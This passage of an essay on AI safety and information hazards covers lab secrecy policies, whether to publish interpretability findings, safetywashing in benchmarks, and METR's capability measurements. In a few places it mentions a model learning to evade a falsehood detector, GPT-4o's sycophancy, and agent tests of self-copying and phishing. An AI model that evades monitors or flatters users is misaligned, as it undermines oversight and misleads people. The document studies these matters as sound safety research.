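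Staff signed non-disclosure agreements, and Conjecture would dismiss anyone who leaked deliberately, including its leaders. The coordinator decided whether a leak was deliberate and had to explain the decision to the people who shared the secret. If Leahy himself came under suspicion, his colleague Gabriel Alfour would judge the case. Conjecture promised to treat mistakes leniently so that people would report them quickly. It mainly wanted to prevent accidental leaks and did not claim these rules would stop a spy.

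Conjecture's list of presumed hazards begins with leaks of code, techniques or theories that make training faster. It also includes letting outsiders know that Conjecture had used, or was merely interested in using, a technique that other people had already published. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. An engineer who hears that a capable team has picked one method out of thousands of papers learns that it is worth trying. The size of the hazard depends on how much attention the organisation gets. A remark by a famous laboratory could send hundreds of engineers back to a forgotten paper, but few people were likely to change their plans because of Conjecture, a new company in London.

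### How likely thirty people are to keep a secret

Conjecture justified its small, separate groups with some arithmetic. If each person keeps a secret with probability *p*, and each person's behaviour is independent of everyone else's, then *n* people all keep it with probability *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. Conjecture worked this out for 30 people, and the same formula gives the figures for smaller groups:

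| Chance that each person keeps the secret | All of 5 people | All of 10 people | All of 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 4% |

For a company to have a 90 per cent chance that all 30 people keep a secret, each person must be about 99.65 per cent reliable (0.9965³⁰ ≈ 0.9), which means about a one in 285 chance of leaking. With five people, 97.9 per cent is enough.

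Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with everyone in the company *will* leak. That follows if each person is 90 or 95 per cent likely to keep a secret. At 99 per cent, a secret shared with all 30 people will probably survive. Conjecture offered no evidence about which figure was right and didn't say what period the figures covered. If each person has a 99 per cent chance of keeping quiet for one year, the chance that all 30 keep quiet for five years is 22 per cent.

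The assumption of independence is doubtful too. Conjecture itself listed circumstances that make leaks more likely, such as long or frightening projects, and having close friends who are not allowed to know. Several of these affect a whole team at once. Suppose nine times in ten a company is calm and each person is 99 per cent reliable, but one time in ten something goes badly wrong and everyone's reliability falls to 59 per cent. Average reliability is still 95 per cent, but the chance that all 30 people keep the secret is about 67 per cent, not the 21 per cent the formula gives, because the leaks are concentrated in the bad times. When people tend to be reliable or unreliable together, the formula overestimates the chance of a leak.

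People may also become less careful as a secret spreads, since each can assume that somebody else has already leaked it. Large groups would then be more likely to leak the secret than the formula predicts. The formula also treats all leaks alike, although an engineer who tells her mother about a training method probably does not bring powerful AI any closer.

Even if the formula is right, dividing people into small groups prevents fewer leaks than it seems to. Suppose 30 people, each with a 95 per cent chance of not leaking, are split into six teams of five, and each team has its own secret. Leaving the coordinator aside, the chance that nobody leaks anything is still 21 per cent, because 30 people could still leak. But each leak now gives away only one secret, so on average between four and five of the six survive. If everyone knew all six and a leaker gave away everything, an average of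 only one or two would survive. Conjecture therefore understated the case for separate groups, which is that they limit the damage when someone leaks.

### Objections to Conjecture's policy

The readers who replied to Conjecture mostly welcomed the policy, and their criticisms were practical. The most detailed came from someone at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong. This person disliked any rule that required everyone to agree, and thought an organisation that needs to move quickly should give each decision to one person, perhaps with several others able to block it together. Another reader noticed that the more people knew a secret, the harder it became to relax the rules on it, while a very small team could relax them easily. This is odd because a secret that many people know is usually less worth guarding.

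The reader from Lightcone also expected outside reviewers to take months over decisions that should take days, and suggested asking them to commit to voting within a month. A busy coordinator could cause similar delays. The reader proposed deadlines: a same-day answer about whether to share a private project with someone, two days for adding a person to a secret one, and five working days for an opinion on changing a project's level. Without such deadlines, a team might finish months late because it was waiting for permission to talk to people who could have helped.

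The reader also objected that Leahy, as the only person who knew every secret, would have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with, and recommended that two people know everything. By Conjecture's own arithmetic, this adds a small risk to every secret. If two people are each 99 per cent reliable, the chance that both keep quiet is 98 per cent. That risk seems worth accepting to have someone who can point out when the chief executive is wrong.

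The most basic complaint was that Conjecture had not explained how to tell whether an idea is hazardous. One reader looked for an explanation and found only a description of a process. Apart from listing presumed hazards, the policy leaves the question to project leaders and the coordinator. Conjecture knew this was a gap. Its default was to make secret any technical project that could "conceivably" help capabilities, and it planned to write better guidelines after trying this for some months. It also told staff that they could discuss an idea freely if it would help alignment and was very unlikely to help capabilities. But an idea that is very unlikely to help capabilities could still conceivably do so, and a cautious employee would treat such an idea differently from a relaxed one.

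### Calls for a shared policy

Nearly two years earlier, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy (2020), in *Needed*, had called for guidelines on which results people should publish and what they should do with the rest. Kosoy wanted the whole alignment community to be able to debate them. Some organisations might already have had their own rules, but if so they weren't comparing them, and each could be acting sensibly while the overall result was bad. For example, if five groups discover the same method and four of them hide it, the fifth can still publish it.

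Some of those who replied doubted that anyone could write such guidelines in advance. New insights are by definition unexpected, so a list of categories will probably leave out the one that matters. One sceptic thought it more useful to require researchers to talk to several senior colleagues before publishing. What gets out would then depend on the organisation with the laxest standards, rather than on the researcher with the laxest standards, as it does when everyone decides alone.

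Another participant thought a rough test was possible, and proposed judging a result in three ways:

- How much does it contribute to something that powerful AI still lacks? It may be clearly insufficient, possibly sufficient or plausibly a full solution.
- How practical is it? An abstract idea is less dangerous than an impractical method, which is less dangerous than a practical one.
- How surprising is it? Combining known ideas is less dangerous than something that comes out of the blue.

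A trick that trains networks slightly faster would rate as very practical but not very surprising, and someone else would probably find it soon. Surprise belongs in the test because withholding a result gains more time when nobody else is close to finding it. The proposal does not explain how to combine the three judgements. Its author recognised that the list of things powerful AI still lacks could be hazardous, in which case the community would have to debate its guidelines in secret.

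A more mathematical suggestion treats alignment and capabilities as two quantities in a race, each with a threshold to reach. If nobody knows where the thresholds are and each result makes only a small difference, a group should publish a result only if its ratio of alignment to capabilities is better than that of future research as a whole. An objector pointed out that a group can go wrong by comparing its result only with the rest of the world's research. Suppose the rest of the world adds 10 units of capabilities and 1 unit of alignment a year, and a group has a result worth 10 units of capabilities and 2 of alignment. Publishing it brings powerful AI a year closer, which gains 2 units of alignment but loses the 1 unit the world would have produced in the extra year, so the group should apparently publish. But if the group itself usually adds 8 units of alignment a year and no capabilities,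 9 units are lost, and it should keep the result to itself. A group that does unusually good safety work should therefore be more reluctant to publish a mediocre result. The units are imaginary, and no one knows how to measure either quantity.

As alternatives to secrecy and full publication, a group could publish a paper without publicising it, expecting few people to read it, or publish it under a false name. One reader answered that software which compares writing styles might later expose the real author and draw more attention to the paper.

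One participant in the discussion also gave a warning from the history of nuclear weapons. In 1979 the US Department of Energy tried to stop a magazine from printing an article by Howard Morland, an anti-weapons activist, about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had compiled it mostly from easily available sources. The government's case weakened when it emerged that some of the supposed secrets had appeared in a students' encyclopedia a few years earlier. The department rarely reacted to such publications, so people took its reaction as a sign that Morland was at least partly right. The participant guessed that the encyclopedia entry had slipped through because different officials remembered different things as secret. A written list like Conjecture's access document would help prevent such lapses, though it wouldn't have helped the department once the article existed.

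Nobody could enforce a shared policy. Kosoy proposed voluntary guidelines, and one supporter preferred to call them "guidance, options, and resources", because authors who disagreed with a rule could publish elsewhere. Under "soft enforcement", people who pledged to follow the guidelines would earn more trust, and others might then share unpublished work with them. Conjecture hoped for something similar when it made its rules public. It expected that two organisations that knew each other's rules could talk more freely, and that anyone who broke an agreement would lose their reputation in a small field. This works only on people who care about their standing among alignment researchers, and most of the engineers who could use a leak don't care about that.

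People also disagreed about who should write the guidelines. One critic thought alignment researchers would be unwise to decide what to withhold without consulting the wider AI research community, whose work was under discussion. The reply was that the guidelines covered alignment researchers' own work, and that the wider AI community was the group they might need to withhold it from.

The argument resumed in December 2023, when Thane Ruthenis proposed a rule in a post listed on the *Information Hazards* topic page. Under this rule, people who had learned something only from other alignment researchers should not pass it on if others thought it dangerous, even if they disagreed themselves. One reader called this a terrible policy because if Alice describes her research and Bob, who has nothing to do with it, thinks it dangerous, the listener has to keep quiet about Alice's work. The reader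 preferred to consider Bob's worry and then decide, while respecting any direct request for secrecy. Ruthenis's rule protects the trust that lets a worried researcher talk to a less worried one. But it gives a veto to whoever is most easily alarmed, and some people in the field regard almost every idea about AI as dangerous.

### What became of the two policies

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described public communication and policy as the institute's new top priority, though MIRI still supported some technical research. It is unclear whether the 2018 rule still applies to that research, but this matters less now because MIRI does much less of the work for which it made the rule.

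Leahy announced in March 2026 that Conjecture was winding down, and he joined ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Conjecture's 2022 policy named people to replace the coordinator but did not cover what should happen to the company's secrets if it closed. Under the policy, every member of a secret project must agree before anyone can release the work, and that agreement is harder to get once members have left for other jobs.

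## Deciding whether to publish a safety finding

Rules like MIRI's and Conjecture's keep a finding private until someone decides what to do with it. Suppose four researchers at a small non-profit are studying why a language model sometimes gives false answers. They find a pattern of network activity that tends to appear when the model contradicts something it has learned, and they build a detector for it. They also notice that about a tenth of the network does almost nothing while the model writes ordinary text. An engineer who skipped that tenth could run the model more cheaply. Their draft paper describes the detector and the idle tenth, and proposes a theory of why parts of a network fall idle.

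Safety researchers have argued for years about whether to publish interpretability research. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) considered the branch of the field that tries to reconstruct the detailed computations inside a network. They thought there was no general answer and recommended differential publishing, which means choosing how widely to share each finding by comparing how much it helps safety with how much it helps capabilities. A group would publish most findings widely, but at first show those that could greatly help capabilities only to a few people it trusts.

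### How a finding could help capabilities

Sometimes a safety finding is itself an improvement in capability, which Hobbhahn and Chan call a direct insight. They knew of no case where trying to make a network easier to understand had also made it more capable. A finding that a tenth of a network is idle would be an exception, because an engineer could use it within days.

A finding can also prompt someone else to have a new idea. The theory that parts of a network sit idle doesn't improve a network by itself, but a designer who reads it might think of a network that uses those parts. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two capabilities papers whose authors had confirmed that they drew on interpretability in this way.

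The detector could speed up the engineers' work. They improve models largely by trial and error, and a tool that shows what a model has learned lets them finish each trial sooner. A company that now pays people to check thousands of answers could have them check only the ones the detector flags.

The detector also poses a risk that has little to do with speeding up AI. If a company trains its model until the detector stops flagging it, the model may learn to give false answers without the pattern the detector looks for. Hobbhahn and Chan compare this to leaking exam questions, and they advise keeping some safety tests in reserve.

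Publishing a safety finding lets other researchers correct it and build on it, and may draw academics, who need publications for their careers, into the field. But Hobbhahn and Chan thought that most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small community working on similar problems. If so, a group can often get much of the benefit by sharing the finding only with that community.

### Choosing an audience

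The most cautious way to share a finding is to send it to a few colleagues who will keep it confidential. Anyone can read a post on LessWrong or its sister site, the Alignment Forum, but a larger share of readers there care about alignment than at any other public venue. A preprint on arXiv, the server where AI researchers post their papers, also reaches academics, who seldom count blog posts as research. A conference paper does the most for its authors' reputations. It also has the most varied readers, most of whom are more interested in making AI work better than in alignment.

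A group can't be sure that its work will reach only the audience it chose. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wrote about "grokking", in which a network suddenly learns to do a task well long after it has memorised the training examples. Many academics learned of the work through a Twitter thread that went viral. A private document is safer, but newcomers to the field rarely see one, and neither do outsiders who might spot mistakes in it.

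A few papers may do most of the harm. If a field publishes 100 papers, and 99 of them each bring powerful AI one hour closer while the other brings it 100 days closer, that one paper accounts for 96 per cent of the total speed-up. Hobbhahn and Chan expect the effects of research to be this lopsided, so a group that has published five minor results without harm shouldn't conclude that a major one will be safe. If one finding in 100 is dangerous, a group that publishes five has a 95 per cent chance of releasing only harmless ones, so its clean record is almost no evidence of good judgement. The benefits are lopsided too. The finding that helps engineers most may be the one that alignment researchers most need, so a group can't simply hide whatever looks important.

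An organisation cannot take back a paper that turns out to be harmful, because copies survive in web archives and anyone who remembers the method can reproduce it.

### The "Hungry Hungry Hippos" case

The best-documented case of a safety finding that helped capabilities began with an Anthropic paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). The paper studies induction heads, small components of language models that continue repeated patterns. If "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text and "Harry" comes up again, an induction head finds the earlier "Harry" and copies the word that followed it. The paper presents evidence, which its authors call preliminary and indirect, that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from the text in front of it. They hoped that reverse-engineering models this way would help make them safe.

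That December, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used the finding in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to design a competitor to the Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. A Transformer uses attention to compare each word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. A state space model instead keeps a running summary of the text so far, so doubling the length only slightly more than doubles the computation. But state space models were worse at predicting language, and Fu and colleagues wanted to know why.

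Fu and colleagues tested models for the skill of an induction head. Each model read a string of symbols and had to recall which one had followed a special marker. Small networks with attention scored 100 per cent, while two existing state space designs scored 36 and 7. Attention also did better on a related test, in which the model had to remember several pairs of symbols. The researchers concluded that state space models had trouble remembering what came after a particular event and comparing words in different places, so they designed a layer called H3 to do both. One part of H3 holds the most recent words, and another can carry an item through the rest of the text. Multiplying their signals together lets the layer store an item when its cue appears and release it when the cue returns. H3 scored 100 per cent on the first test and 99.8 on the second.

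H3 also did better on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained models of about 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

| Design | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| S4D, an earlier state space model | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces, another earlier one | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | 19.8 |
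| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

The last design, which had two attention layers, beat the Transformer, and larger versions with up to 2.7 billion parameters generated text 2.4 times as fast as Transformers. But the older Gated State Spaces design did almost as well once it also had two attention layers. In these mixed models, the layer inspired by induction heads improved perplexity by only 0.2.

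H3 alarmed safety researchers on Twitter, which was one reason Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their post. A few months after H3, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) extended the design, again using tests that came from interpretability. The new model matched a Transformer with 20 per cent less training computation, and on texts of about 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) its central operation ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised form of attention. People who worried about interpretability could now point to two designs that had used the same safety paper to make language models more efficient. One of these people could name only one new alignment method from interpretability, a way of steering a model by adding to its internal activity.

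Others thought that H3 changed little. They said that engineers had credited interpretability for earlier designs, none of which had reached the best models. They expected the same of H3 because of what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson: simple methods with more computing power usually overtake clever designs. Fu and colleagues might also have designed H3 without Anthropic's paper. Researchers were working on state space models before it appeared, and the test with pairs of symbols came from elsewhere.

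Later research gives some support to each side. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) called H3 the basis of the best-known state space designs and used the same induction-head test. But they also found that H3's multiplication wasn't enough. When a model had to copy certain symbols separated by irregular gaps, H3 got 57 per cent right. The score rose to 99.7 per cent when they let the content of the text control what the model remembered, which they called selection. In their comparison on language tasks, the largest H3 model scored slightly lower on average than Pythia, an ordinary Transformer of similar size, though the two weren't trained identically. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these designs, describes H3 as the first to close most of the gap with attention, and says selection replaced it a year later.

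Large models now use descendants of Mamba. The chip maker NVIDIA built the family described in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) mostly from Mamba-2 layers and layers of another common type, with only a few attention layers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a version with 550 billion parameters that produces text 1.6 to 5.9 times as fast as three other leading open models, with similar accuracy. So the prediction that such designs would not survive at scale was wrong. But NVIDIA also sped up the model in several other ways, and Gu and Dao came up with selection. Research on induction heads contributed a test that showed designers what their models lacked. Designers who already knew that their models predicted text badly would probably have found the missing skill some other way. Nobody has measured how much time Anthropic's paper saved them, but it seems more likely to have been months than years.

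### Whether to publish interpretability at all

Hobbhahn and Chan collected opinions from other researchers. One, who signed only as Richard, thought it straightforwardly good to publish almost all mechanistic interpretability research. He suspected that most objections came from a moral rule against helping capabilities rather than from an estimate of the harm. A reader agreed, arguing that publishing must help interpretability more than capabilities because far fewer people work on interpretability. People who want secrecy use the same imbalance to argue the opposite, saying that if most of the people who could use a finding work on capabilities, most of its uses will be in capabilities work.

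Both arguments can be right, depending on how a finding helps. Suppose 100 people work on interpretability and 10,000 on capabilities. If a paper saves each field ten person-years of work, it moves interpretability ahead by a tenth of a year and capabilities by only a thousandth, so the researchers should publish it. If it instead saves everyone in both fields a week that year, both speed up by the same 2 per cent, and the difference in their sizes gives no reason to publish. A tool for examining networks is probably closer to the first case, since most capabilities engineers will never use it, whereas a better design for all language models is closer to the second. Engineers also have many other ways to improve a model, so one more may hardly matter to them, while alignment researchers may have no other way to detect when a model is lying.

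Nanda strongly opposed secrecy too. He wanted a large field that included academics, and he accepted that some of them would be excited about capabilities. He thought "do no harm" was an unrealistic standard and that trying to trace indirect effects would paralyse people. Before publishing, though, he would ask whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of networks. The idle tenth would fail this test if the paper reported only the saving, and might pass if it added the theory. That is a problem, because the theory may be the more dangerous of the two. The test is good for catching tricks, but the induction heads paper would have passed, even though Nanda named it as an example of the kind of direct effect that concerned him.

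Nanda also thought that choosing what to research matters more than choosing what to publish. Stephen Casper, another interpretability researcher, suggested that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it. A group that follows this advice has fewer secrets to keep, and its staff don't spend months on papers they can't publish. The advice works best when the danger is visible in advance, as with a project to make training cheaper. It wouldn't have helped the four researchers, who had set out to study false answers and found the idle tenth by accident. Casper also pointed out that many methods for making networks easier to understand make them perform worse, and those methods seem especially safe to publish.

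In 2023, Soares thought that interpretability was not close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would hinder the field's growth. But he expected that if interpretability ever became good enough to help substantially with alignment, researchers would first stumble on large improvements to capabilities, and he wanted them to start keeping their work private before then. Ideally, they would share everything within a large community whose members had promised not to use it to advance capabilities.

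His argument holds only if findings that are more useful for alignment also tend to be more useful for capabilities, which Hobbhahn and Chan thought likely. Another contributor, Lucius, thought alignment might require people to understand a language model well enough to write a program by hand that was about as good as GPT-2, and that anyone who knew that much could probably build far stronger AI. If that is right, the field has done no harm so far only because it has made little progress.

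It is hard to know when to stop publishing. Research on induction heads influenced the H3 architecture within a year, but large models built on that line of work came much later, so a field that waited for proof of harm would stop publishing too late. For this reason, Lucius wanted researchers to set up confidentiality agreements early. These agreements would also require people at competing organisations to trust each other, and some of the best interpretability researchers work for companies that sell AI.

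Evidence that interpretability improves models has grown since then. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) cited H3 and a related design called BASED, better ways of steering language models, and a discovery about how image models store information that led to better image models. Potts also credited close study of Transformers with better methods for tracking word order, which helped models handle very long texts. The list is generous, because Potts was defending the field against people who call it useless and counted almost any careful analysis of a network as interpretability. But Potts acknowledged that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer, and could not name a clear success. When one version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and no internal analysis is publicly known to have helped fix it.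 On this account, capabilities have benefited first, as Soares feared, though only modestly so far.

Some people would stop publishing ideas about AI altogether. One writer argued that almost any insight helps capabilities more than alignment, because building an aligned superintelligence is harder than building one of any kind and far fewer people are trying. The writer said alignment researchers should share ideas only in private with people they trust, or keep them to themselves if they have nobody to tell. The writer also argued that repeating a public idea still helps capabilities by drawing attention to it, and that the small harms from publishing minor ideas add up.

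The point about attention is sound, but the rule gives the same answer for trivial and major findings. It also depends on the claim that almost nothing helps alignment more. The writer conceded that alignment would be harder to solve if researchers couldn't talk in public, but didn't estimate how much harder. After years of open publication, critics of interpretability still rely mainly on work that built on a single paper. That is weak support for staying silent about everything, though it is a fair reason to be careful with findings as general as induction heads.

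### Measuring safety and capabilities together

During the same debates, one defender of interpretability proposed measuring a new method's effects instead of arguing about them. Researchers would apply the method to a model and record the model's scores on a safety test and on tests of general ability. If the safety score rises and the others don't, the method has improved safety without helping capabilities.

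Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether safety tests measure something distinct from general ability in the first place. They combined the results of language models on a dozen ordinary benchmarks into one capabilities score and checked whether models that scored higher on it also scored higher on safety benchmarks. They used a rank correlation, which is 100 per cent if two tests put the models in the same order and minus 100 per cent if the order is reversed. These are some of the results for models trained to chat:

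| What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| Gives answers that people prefer | 62% to 79% |
| Resists jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards) | −28% to −43% |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| Lacks knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −88% |

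Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capabilities. A company could improve its score on these just by training a bigger model, and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues also found that plausible arguments were a poor way to predict which benchmarks these would be. They recommended that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark report its correlation with capabilities.

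Those correlations can be fragile. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran several safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one benchmark, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether each is safe. If the score is the average of the model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe ones, its correlation with a test of general knowledge is 0.71. If the same answers are scored by the share of safe records the model correctly clears, the correlation is only 0.16, down from 0.85 when only nine models had been tested. A group could therefore call the same benchmark a measure of safety or of capability, depending on which score it chose and how many models it tested.

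Even if more capable models reliably tend to do better on a safety test, a method that raises the safety score might do nothing for capabilities, so the correlation alone can't settle whether to publish the method. To measure the method's effect on capabilities, researchers have to test the same model with and without it, as the original proposal recommends. Ren and colleagues warn that later researchers often drop such controls. They also left interpretability out of their study because it had no well-established benchmarks.

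Comparing a model's capabilities before and after can catch a finding that improves them directly. The more serious gap is that it will miss a finding that gives someone else an idea. The induction heads paper explained existing models without changing them, so the comparison would have shown no gain in capabilities. The gain came when other people used the explanation to design something new.

### Anthropic's publication policy

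Anthropic publishes a great deal of interpretability research and competes to build the most capable models. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company said that it rarely published its work on capabilities. Christopher Olah, who led its interpretability research, said that Anthropic weighed each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of acceleration, rather than considering any whole area of research safe to publish, and that it formally reviewed difficult cases. He thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company considered safe.

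This is differential publishing, and it is sensible not to approve all interpretability research for publication automatically. But outsiders can't see the standard Anthropic applies or the papers it has held back. They also can't tell how the company weighs the risk that a finding will help a competitor, which would be a commercial reason to withhold it.

Readers doubted from the start that the policy went far enough. In a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, one recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to stay near the front in capabilities but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. The reader thought that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, seemed ahead of other public models when it came out, and feared that Anthropic and OpenAI were pushing each other to move faster.

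Anthropic has since encouraged more people to work on interpretability. In August 2025 it and Goodfire, an interpretability company, organised a meeting of academic and industry researchers on the field's next five years. In an essay that year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave safety as a reason for interpretability research but also described a commercial benefit. He wrote that companies can't use AI for some purposes because nobody can explain its decisions, and that in mortgage lending the law may require an explanation. Better interpretability could open those markets. The extra revenue could pay for larger models, which would speed up AI even if no engineer learned anything from the research.

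None of this breaks a rule about publishing capabilities work, because such a rule doesn't cover interpretability papers or products. But it is much harder to reconcile with a general aim of not speeding up AI, because the models Anthropic sells probably affect the speed of the AI race far more than any paper it keeps private.

### The four researchers decide

The non-profit in the example has no products, so most of its influence comes from its papers. The researchers first test the same model with and without each result. The detector catches 84 of 100 planted false answers, while the best existing method catches 60. The detector only observes the model, so the model's general scores don't change. Skipping the idle tenth makes the model 8 per cent cheaper to run and lowers its general score from 71.0 to 70.8.

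Next they consult an engineer who has trained large models and whom they trust to keep quiet. She expects that several companies have already found similar savings and that the rest will find them within six months. She can't tell whether the theory of idle parts would lead to anything.

They decide to post the detector as a preprint, because many safety groups could use it and it would save engineers only a little time. They keep a third of the planted falsehoods private. If a company trains its model to evade the detector, they can use these to check whether the model still gives false answers of kinds it didn't see in training.

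They leave out the finding that a tenth of the network is idle. Publishing it would probably do little harm, but it wouldn't help safety, so they have no reason to accept even a little harm. They also remove the detector paper's chart of activity in every part of the network, because a careful reader could find the idle tenth there.

The theory is the hardest to judge. They guess that it has a 2 per cent chance of inspiring a design that brings powerful AI 30 days closer, which is an average speed-up of 0.6 days. The figure is rough, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case in which the theory turns out to be important. But the theory might also explain why the detector misses 16 falsehoods in every 100. They send it privately to five alignment researchers, ask whether it helps them improve the detector, and agree to decide again in six months. If it does help, they will show it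 to more safety groups before considering a public paper. If another team publishes the same theory first, they will release their own version, because secrecy would then only keep it from people who could use it for safety.

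## Reporting what AI systems can do

The four researchers could leave the idle tenth out of their paper because their main finding was about something else, but an evaluator's main finding is what AI can do. Officials can't prepare for models that can break into computers unless somebody tells them that such models exist and roughly how good they are. Investors and rival developers can read the same report and decide that the technology deserves more money. Making the report vague doesn't help much, because an official who hears only that AI is improving has no reason to act this year rather than next.

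Evaluators also learn methods for improving a model's performance. A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, and one done with too little effort will miss abilities that a determined user would find later. Evaluators therefore try to get the model to perform as well as it can, for example by giving it tools and rewriting its instructions, and may build a more capable system in the process.

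### What ARC Evals left out in 2023

In August 2023 ARC Evals, the team that became METR, released its first public report on such tests. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues tested whether AI could acquire money and computers, copy itself and cope with unexpected problems. They built agents by combining GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude with software that let the model type commands and use a web browser. They gave the agents 12 tasks, from looking something up on Wikipedia to running a phishing campaign, which tricks people into giving away passwords. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

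ARC Evals did not publish the complete transcripts of what the agents did, or its more detailed notes on their strengths and weaknesses. *Managing risks of our own work* explains why. OpenAI had described some of ARC Evals' earlier tests in the system card for GPT-4, a document about the model's abilities and risks. Toran Bruce Richards, an engineer, told the team that this description had inspired him to write Auto-GPT, a program that turns GPT-4 into an agent. ARC Evals thought somebody would probably have built such a program soon anyway, since a similar project, LangChain, had started earlier and independently.

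ARC Evals' best guess was that publishing everything would have lowered the overall risk. It broadly accepted Christiano's case for openness, though with less confidence than he had, and its staff disagreed. It also guessed that most stakeholders would have approved of fuller publication. But some reviewers of a draft had significant concerns, and there had been little public discussion of the question, so for the time being the team held back some material, which it could still release later.

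Safety researchers could ask to see the omitted material, and ARC Evals planned to share some of it with policymakers and AI companies. Sharing it with the companies was risky because they were best able to use a list of an agent's weaknesses. They could also observe their own models' failures, so sharing the list may have done little harm. But this means the omissions mainly affected start-ups and amateurs, who were less likely to bring powerful AI closer.

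Even amateurs could reproduce results from the report without the missing details. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes how one programmer did so with an agent written from scratch, after spending perhaps two or three hours improving its instructions. The programmer skipped the last three tasks because the agent would almost certainly have failed them. Barnes later told the podcaster Daniel Filan, in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, that her team had forecast how quickly the public would improve on its testers' results with GPT-4, and that the improvement was smaller than expected. The transcripts therefore probably contained no important secrets, but leaving them out meant that outsiders couldn't check the team's account of why the agents failed.

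### How METR makes the time-horizon graph

METR has been much more open with its best-known work, a graph it published in March 2025. The graph plots each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a given success rate, usually 50 per cent.

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times so that one very slow person doesn't distort the result. For the other tasks it relies on estimates. METR's David Rein gave examples in Filan's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Picking out the file most likely to contain a password takes a few seconds. Writing a short program that processes a table of data takes an experienced person a few minutes. One of the hardest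 tasks, repairing a neural network after someone has scrambled the part that represents words, takes about eight hours.

METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is a half. If *h* is two hours and β is 0.7, the model has a 67 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 33 per cent chance of completing a four-hour one. It has an 80 per cent chance of completing a task of about half an hour.

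A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. The model usually finishes much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that the tasks are tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can mark. The human times come from people who were new to each problem, as a freelancer would be.

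The original paper covered twelve models, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The table combines figures from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of that paper, with later ones from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
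| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Progress has recently been faster than the seven-month trend. In September 2025 Rein thought, with low confidence, that the horizon was now doubling every four months. At that rate it would reach eight hours in spring 2026 and 16 in the autumn. METR's estimates reached 12 hours in February. In January Ajeya Cotra had predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she had joined METR and already thought this prediction was much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

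The estimates have also become much less certain. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved so many of the hardest tasks that few remained that could measure its limit. METR had enlarged its set of tasks only a month earlier, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and had re-estimated 14 models. In May it added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

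Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

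### Discouraging a contest over the graph

METR concentrates on software and AI research because it worries most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of improving AI and progress becomes too fast for people to check. Companies want their models to be good at the same work. One reader of the graph found it very helpful for thinking about timelines, but said the test behind it was among the last that companies should be trying to do well on.

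A METR researcher, speaking personally, replied that nobody could make such a measure prominent during an AI boom without creating some hype. The researcher still thought the project did far more good than harm, and listed choices METR had made that might reduce the pressure to compete:

- It didn't colour the models by company.
- It didn't publish a leaderboard.
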